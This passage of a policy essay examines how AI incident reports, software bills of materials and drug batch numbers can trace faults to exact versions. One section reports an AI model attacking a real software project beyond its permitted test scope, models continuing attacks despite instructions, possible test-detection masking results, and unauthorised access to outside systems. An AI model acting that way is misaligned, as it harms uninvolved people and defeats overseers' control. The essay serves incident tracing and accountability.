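AI services also change much more often than drugs. If every change needed a 30-day notice, a provider that makes 60 changes a year would have about five notices pending at any time, and ten such providers would have nearly 50. A coding model with a new checkpoint every five hours would have 144 pending. At that rate, a regulator can realistically approve only the procedure for making changes, as the FDA does with change plans, and check samples of the results.

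The speed of software changes also lets providers undo bad ones quickly. OpenAI restored the old GPT-4o in about 24 hours, whereas nobody can take back a tablet that a patient has swallowed. A rule should let providers return to an approved version immediately, because a 30-day wait would have kept the flattering model in use for another month. Where a provider can undo a change quickly and the likely harm is mild, good monitoring may protect people better than prior approval. Prior approval is more valuable for changes that nobody can reverse, such as publishing the weights of a model that has become much better at designing pathogens.

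## Tracing a failure to the versions and products affected

Review rules will always let some faults through, as the Eprex case showed. Investigators then have to trace the failure to the version that caused it and look for every other product with the same fault.

Suppose a hospital's triage assistant, which a software vendor sells and runs on another company's model, gives dangerous advice. The hospital knows only the product's name and the time of the advice. The vendor might be able to tell from its logs which prompt and filter were active and which snapshot of the model handled the request, and the model's developer could then rerun it. If the snapshot caused the failure, the developer has to find every customer that uses it, and those customers have to find their own users. If the vendor's prompt was the cause, the problem affects the vendor's 40 other hospitals but not the developer's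 other customers.

A useful record therefore contains the time, the place where people used the product, an identifier for each part of the configuration (which can be a content hash), and the inputs and outputs, including anything that tools retrieved. Tracing a failure also requires a list of the products that contain each part, which a good register could partly supply. Saving the logs is most urgent, because nobody can recreate them later. The European Commission's Code of Practice warns that information about an incident is often scattered and may be overwritten before the provider learns that anything went wrong.

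### What incident reports have to contain

Four reporting schemes differ in how much of this they require. The EU has one for general-purpose models with systemic risk and another for high-risk systems, for which the Commission drafted a form, *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act* (2025). California's SB 53 contains the third. The fourth is a template the OECD offers governments, designed for use across countries and set out in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025).

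| Scheme | Who reports | What the report must say about the version |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice, Measure 9.2 | Signatories whose models have systemic risk | "The model involved" |
| AI Act, Article 73 (draft form) | Mainly providers of high-risk systems | Software and firmware version, product model, serial number and batch; no field for the prompt, filters or underlying AI model |
| SB 53 | Frontier developers; members of the public may also report | Nothing specific |
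| OECD framework | Anyone | Name and version of the system, both optional |

Since "model" in the Code means whichever versions the context requires, the AI Office could reasonably insist on an exact snapshot, but a signatory could also write "GPT-5" and argue that it had answered the question. The Commission published a reporting template on 4 November 2025 (Digital Policy Alert, *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*), and the law firm act legal lists the same nine items for it as Measure 9.2 contains (*Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). Oddly, a provider has clearer instructions to name the version when it describes its training data than when it reports that its model has contributed to a death. In its template for public summaries of training data, the European Commission (2025) includes a field for "Versioned model name(s)" and asks for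 a unique identifier there.

Measure 9.2 is stronger on causes, since it requires the provider to analyse what led to the incident and describe the model's outputs, the inputs and any safeguards that failed. But this analysis can come later than the first report, which is due between two and 15 days after the provider learns of its model's involvement. The deadline is two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure and ten days for a death. Until the incident is resolved, the provider must send further reports at least every four weeks. A provider that releases models as quickly as DeepSeek could have replaced the model several times before it sent the analysis, so the first report should identify the exact version.

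Signatories must keep their documentation of an incident for at least five years. The measure doesn't explicitly require them to keep the weights, which anyone would need to reproduce the failure.

The Article 73 form suits physical devices better than AI services. It has separate fields for a serial number, a batch number and firmware, but a provider would have to put a chatbot's system prompt in the general description. A bigger problem is that the form has no field for the underlying AI model. If the providers of 20 of the 3,000 imaginary hiring tools that share one model each reported discrimination, the form's fields would not show the authorities that the tools had a model in common. The EU database number on the form would not help much, since the database has no field for the model either. The form does have a useful question about whether the provider has reviewed its risk assessment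 after the incident and still considers it adequate.

This form will have little use before December 2027, when the first rules for high-risk systems apply. The European Commission (2025) also left general-purpose models out of its draft guidance on Article 73, so one failure could lead to two reports, one to a national authority about the hiring tool and one to the AI Office about the model. The 2026 amendments simplify reporting for some companies. Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* explains that providers of high-risk systems under the AI Office's exclusive supervision must report incidents directly to that office.

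SB 53 requires frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. A report must include the incident's date, the reasons it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of a frontier model. The statute doesn't explicitly require the model's name, though a developer would presumably give it in the description. The Office designs the reporting system and appears free to add a field for the exact version.

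Perset and colleagues' template for reporting incidents has 29 fields, chosen from 88 candidates, and seven are compulsory. The date, the developer's name, the system's name and version, and the steps to reproduce the failure are optional. Making the version optional makes sense for members of the public, who usually can't find out which snapshot answered them, but less sense for the company that runs the service. Perset and colleagues say that countries can make more fields compulsory. Submitters must already state their relation to the incident, so a government could require the version only from people who work for the developer or the company that deployed the system.

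Separate rules for the public and for companies would also fit the proposal by Dixon and Frase (2025), in *AI Incidents*, to combine mandatory, voluntary and citizen reports. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) includes anonymity among seven basic choices in designing a scheme. Anonymous reporting makes the first form more important, because if an engineer leaves out the version, investigators may have no way to ask for it later.

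It can be unclear whether an incident is reportable. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents was reportable under the Act, but that future incidents may not be.

Public databases are a poor substitute for these reports. The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor has drawn its entries from news stories, and its main fields include the type of harm, industry and country, but not the system's version. Nobody seems to have measured how often such databases identify an exact version. The share is probably low, because an entry taken from the news can include a version only if the journalist knew it.

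### The Grok image episode

In late December 2025, reports appeared that Grok could generate sexualised images of real people, including minors. Journalists mostly called the product just "Grok", a name that covered an account on X, a separate app, a website and models that other companies could use through an API.

The company first restricted who could use the feature and where. In January 2026 it limited image generation by Grok's public account to paying subscribers, and days later it announced technical blocks on certain edits to pictures of real people. Journalists found that Grok's separate app still accepted some of these requests. Outsiders could not see whether the company also retrained the image model in this period, so it remained unclear which version was at fault and which was behind the fix.

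Ristea and Mavroudis note that the European Commission opened its proceedings under the Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms. The Commission could do this without knowing which version of the image model was involved, because that law places duties on the company that runs the platform. It would need to know the version to judge the remedy. If the company had retrained the image model, products that used the new weights would probably have become safer. If it had only added a filter to the account on X, a business that called the image model through the API might still have the original fault.

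A tester who got refusals for the same requests in February could not tell these cases apart, and neither could a business that had built its own product on the model. A dated list of changes to the model, filters and editing feature would have let both answer most of their questions without revealing how these components worked.

Such lists have become more important since the EU's ban on systems that make these images took effect on 2 December 2026. A provider's liability can depend on its safeguards, so a court would have to establish which safeguards were running, and where, on the day someone made the image.

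### Replaying one failure on other versions

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well AI models could carry out cyberattacks in simulated networks. During one test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project whose maintainer was not involved in the exercise. The attempt failed, and AISI found no real-world harm.

XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times and found 19 actions outside the permitted scope, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs. AISI had deliberately switched on internet access, and the safeguards against cyberattacks that Anthropic uses on its generally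 released models were off. A report naming only "Mythos 5" would therefore omit much of what made the incident possible.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) later replayed the incident on other models. On a long task, a model periodically replaces its record of earlier work with a summary to save space. The researchers gave seven models the summary from just before the attack and simulated the internet. To see whether the models would stop, they also added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise.

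Six of the seven models continued with the attack in at least some runs, the exception being Claude Opus 5.5. Mythos 5 continued in every run even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it still continued in three of 25 runs. An order that recalled only the model named in the incident report would have missed five others, including two from another company.

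The researchers then built 100 new simulated scenarios and tested eight models on them. They measured how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to a target outside its task, and examined the models' written reasoning to see why they stopped when they did.

| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery | Main stated reason for stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
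| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or outside the task |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Mythos 5 made the attempt 200 times as often as Mythos 5.1, so a single finding for "Mythos" would have been badly wrong about one of them. But the table does not clearly separate faulty versions from sound ones. An investigator would have to decide whether a model that attacks in 1% of runs has the fault. GPT-5.5 never attempted a delivery here, but it would be a mistake to declare it unaffected, since it mostly stopped because of practical obstacles and it continued the attack in some replays of the original incident.

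It is also hard to say which version fixed the problem. The newer Anthropic models more often identified the scenario as a possible test of their alignment, meaning whether they would act as intended. Mythos 5 did so in only 2% of runs. AISI says it cannot rule out that the newer models behaved better because they detected the test. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic thinks improved training may have contributed. The result for GPT-6 Astra is uncertain for a related reason, since in 89% of runs its output described its tool results as fabricated.

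The replay depended on complete transcripts, including the models' full reasoning, and on access to older models with their cyber safeguards off. Järviniemi and colleagues had both, but outside investigators rarely do. None of the four reporting schemes would have supplied all of this.

Anthropic's search for similar incidents shows how much work it takes to find every case. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cyber tests in which it thought Claude might have reached the internet. It found three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to outside systems. In August it discovered that the scan had missed some transcripts, which contained a fourth incident, from January. It then ran an automatic filter over about 481 million transcripts. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that the filter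 picked out and found nothing else as serious.

A log of which tests had internet access might not have shortened this search, because a configuration error had connected the tests. Investigators sometimes need evidence of what a system did, such as the addresses it contacted, as well as its official settings. Anthropic publicly identified the model in the fourth incident as "an early version of Claude Opus 4.6". An outside evaluator could not use that description to request the same checkpoint.

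### How a software bill of materials works

Most programs contain components that other people wrote, and a fault in one component can affect thousands of products. A software bill of materials, or SBOM, is a machine-readable list of a program's components. In July 2021 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration published a minimum set of seven fields:

- the supplier of the component
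- its name
- its version
- any other unique identifiers
- its relationship to the other components
- the author of the SBOM
- the date and time of the SBOM

Two common formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, allow a company's software to read lists from many suppliers. When a new entry appears in the CVE catalogue of vulnerabilities, the company can compare the affected component and versions with its lists:

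affected(p) if some component c in SBOM(p) has its name and version in the CVE entry

Here p is a product. The comparison takes seconds if the lists are complete and use the same names as the catalogue.

In December 2021, security researchers disclosed a severe flaw in Log4j, a free component that many Java programs use to record events. An attacker could send a program a specially written piece of text, and when Log4j recorded it, the program could download and run the attacker's code. The CVE entry gave the flaw the number CVE-2021-44228. It affected most versions from 2.0-beta9 to 2.14.1 of the part called log4j-core. Four imaginary products show how a company could have sorted its software:

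| Product | What its SBOM lists | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Payroll | log4j-core 2.14.1 | Match; the company must update it |
| Booking | log4j-core 2.17.1 | No match; this version contains the fix |
| Archive | log4j-api 2.14.1 only | No match; the flaw is in a different part |
| Reporting | log4j-core 2.14.1 | Match, but the supplier has removed the vulnerable code |

The fourth product would raise a false alarm. Its supplier can prevent this with a VEX (Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange) statement, which gives a product one of four statuses: affected, not affected, fixed or under investigation. A supplier that chooses "not affected" should give a reason, for instance that the vulnerable code is absent or that an attacker cannot reach it. Customers still have to trust the supplier's analysis, but they can see what the supplier claimed and when.

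The Archive row reflects a mistake made in the response to the Log4j vulnerability. In *Understanding the Impact of Apache Log4j Vulnerability* (2021), James Wetter and Nicky Ringland of Google first counted more than 35,000 affected Java packages, over 8% of those in the main public collection. The CVE entry had wrongly named log4j-api as well as log4j-core. After a correction limited the entry to log4j-core, the count fell to about 17,000, or 4%.

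Wetter and Ringland also found that in over 80% of the packages in their first count, Log4j was more than one level down. The developer had used a component that relied on Log4j, either directly or through further components. Many companies therefore did not know that their products contained it. The US Cyber Safety Review Board reported in 2022 that one federal department had spent 33,000 hours responding to the flaw, about 16 years of work for one person. SBOMs could have shortened the search for affected products, though they would not have fixed the flaw.

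The first repair, version 2.15.0, was incomplete, and the project released 2.16.0 within days. A company that had recorded the version installed in each product could search for 2.15.0 to find those that still needed the second update, while one that had recorded only "Log4j fixed" would have had to check its products again.

### Whether SBOMs are accurate and common

An SBOM works only if it lists the components that are in the product, and the programs that generate SBOMs often disagree. In *On the Correctness of Metadata-Based SBOM Generation* (2024), Sheng Yu and colleagues ran four popular generators on thousands of open-source projects. All four omitted some components, and their lists were inconsistent with one another. *Challenges of Producing Software Bill of Materials for Java* (2023), by Musard Balliu and colleagues, also found substantial differences between six tools on Java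 projects, like those Log4j affected.

In an emergency, omissions from a product's component list are more dangerous than false matches. A false match wastes an hour of an engineer's time, but nobody investigates a product whose list omits the faulty component. A company can reduce this risk by making the list while it builds the software, when its tools can record exactly what they include, instead of scanning the finished product.

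Figures for SBOM adoption come mainly from surveys. The Linux Foundation surveyed 412 organisations in 2021 and found that 47% were producing or using SBOMs in some way. That group could include organisations with SBOMs for only a few products, so the share of software with a usable SBOM was probably much lower.

From December 2027, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require makers of most software and connected devices to draw up a software bill of materials (SBOM), though they will not have to publish it. The SBOM must list at least the product's top-level components. Log4j was usually included indirectly, through another component, so a company that listed only top-level components could still fail to find a similar flaw.

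### Bills of materials for AI

AI developers can use extended versions of the same formats. CycloneDX added support for machine-learning models in 2023, with fields for a model's architecture, training datasets, intended uses and limitations. SPDX 3.0, released in 2024, has separate fields for AI models and datasets. Both formats can also record that one model was derived from another. This would help trace the 2,700 Hugging Face derivatives of four small models, provided that whoever made each derivative entered the exact base version.

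Governments published guidance on these lists in 2025. In July, India's computer emergency response team, CERT-In, included AI bills of materials in its technical guidelines. Cybersecurity agencies from the G7 countries also set out a shared vision for them. In August, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency proposed new minimum fields for all SBOMs, including a hash of each component. A hash would be particularly useful for weights, since two files with the same model name may differ in precision or later training.

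The lists work best when a company has the model's files. DeepSeek offers the same models for download and through its API, so a customer's list could have either of these entries:

| | Downloaded DeepSeek-V3.1 | deepseek-chat through the API in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Name | DeepSeek-V3.1 | deepseek-chat |
| Version | An exact release | Whatever the alias led to that day |
| Hash of the weights | The customer can compute it | Only DeepSeek can compute it |
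| Serving software | The customer chooses and records it | DeepSeek chooses it |
| Filters | The customer's own | The customer's own, plus any that DeepSeek applies |

A list that a customer made in August 2025 could have been wrong by the end of September, even if the customer's program had not changed. To keep it accurate, the customer would need to log the identifier that the API returned with each answer. CycloneDX lets companies record outside services as well as components, but they can record only what a service's provider has disclosed.

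CycloneDX 1.5 and SPDX 3.0 also lack a dedicated field for system prompts. A company could list the prompt as a configuration file and add its hash, but other companies' software would have no standard way to find it. In the Grok incidents of 2025, a bill of materials that covered only weights, datasets and code libraries might have looked the same before and after someone changed the prompt.

Even a complete list would have to be checked against a record of known faults. The CVE catalogue covers flaws in the software that runs AI models, but it would not normally include a snapshot that flatters users or gives poor medical advice. Regulators or developers would have to publish notices that name the snapshots in which evaluators found a fault and give the test and the failure rate, because a model may show a fault only some of the time. None of VEX's four statuses could convey a partial fix,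 such as a filter that blocks 99% of the bad outputs and lets 1% through.

A search for the hash of R1's weights would also miss models distilled from R1, such as DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. A search of training datasets would find that model if its maker had recorded which version of R1 generated the examples it was trained on.

### Batch numbers for biological drugs

A drug's brand name and batch number help investigators trace different kinds of fault. Patients fell ill after taking Eprex from many batches over several years, so the important clues were the brand and the date of the reformulation. If one day's production had been contaminated instead, investigators would have needed the batch number to find the remaining vials.

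The same difference exists in AI. A snapshot's name could be enough to trace a fault in its weights. Tracing Anthropic's faults of August and September 2025 would also have required the server's configuration, the equivalent of the batch, because those faults affected only some requests, depending on which servers handled them.

Since July 2012, EU law has required member states to take all appropriate measures to identify, by name and batch number, any biological medicine in a report of a suspected side effect. National authorities must follow up incomplete reports where necessary. This is much clearer than a duty to identify "the model involved", but in practice it has worked well only for names.

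*Traceability of Biopharmaceuticals in Spontaneous Reporting Systems* (2013), by Niels Vermeer and colleagues, examined reports mostly from before the new rule and found batch numbers for about 24% of biological drugs in the American database and 21% in the European one. *Identifiability of Biologicals in Adverse Drug Reaction Reports Received From European Clinical Practice* (2019), by Vermeer and other researchers, covered 2011 to 2016. More than nine in ten of the European reports identified the product by name, but only about one in five included a batch number, so the new rule had apparently made little difference.

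The missing numbers greatly reduce the chance of noticing a bad batch. Suppose five patients react to the same batch, their doctors all report it, and investigators become suspicious once two reports name that batch. If each report includes the batch number with probability q, the chance of reaching two is

1 − (1 − q)⁵ − 5q(1 − q)⁴

The investigators would notice the pattern 26% of the time if q were 20%, and 99% of the time if q were 80%.

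Doctors usually remember which brand they prescribed, but the batch number is on a package that someone else may have opened and thrown away weeks before the patient became ill. Requiring the batch number on the report does not help if nobody wrote it down. Hospitals can solve this by scanning a barcode containing the batch number into the patient's file when they give the drug.

AI companies could do this more easily because their services already exchange data with the customer's software. A provider could attach a configuration identifier to every answer, and the hospital's triage assistant could save it beside the patient's record without a doctor seeing it. OpenAI's fingerprint code came close to this, but its newer interface does not return the code. A hospital using that interface would have to ask OpenAI which configuration answered at 10.40 on 3 March.
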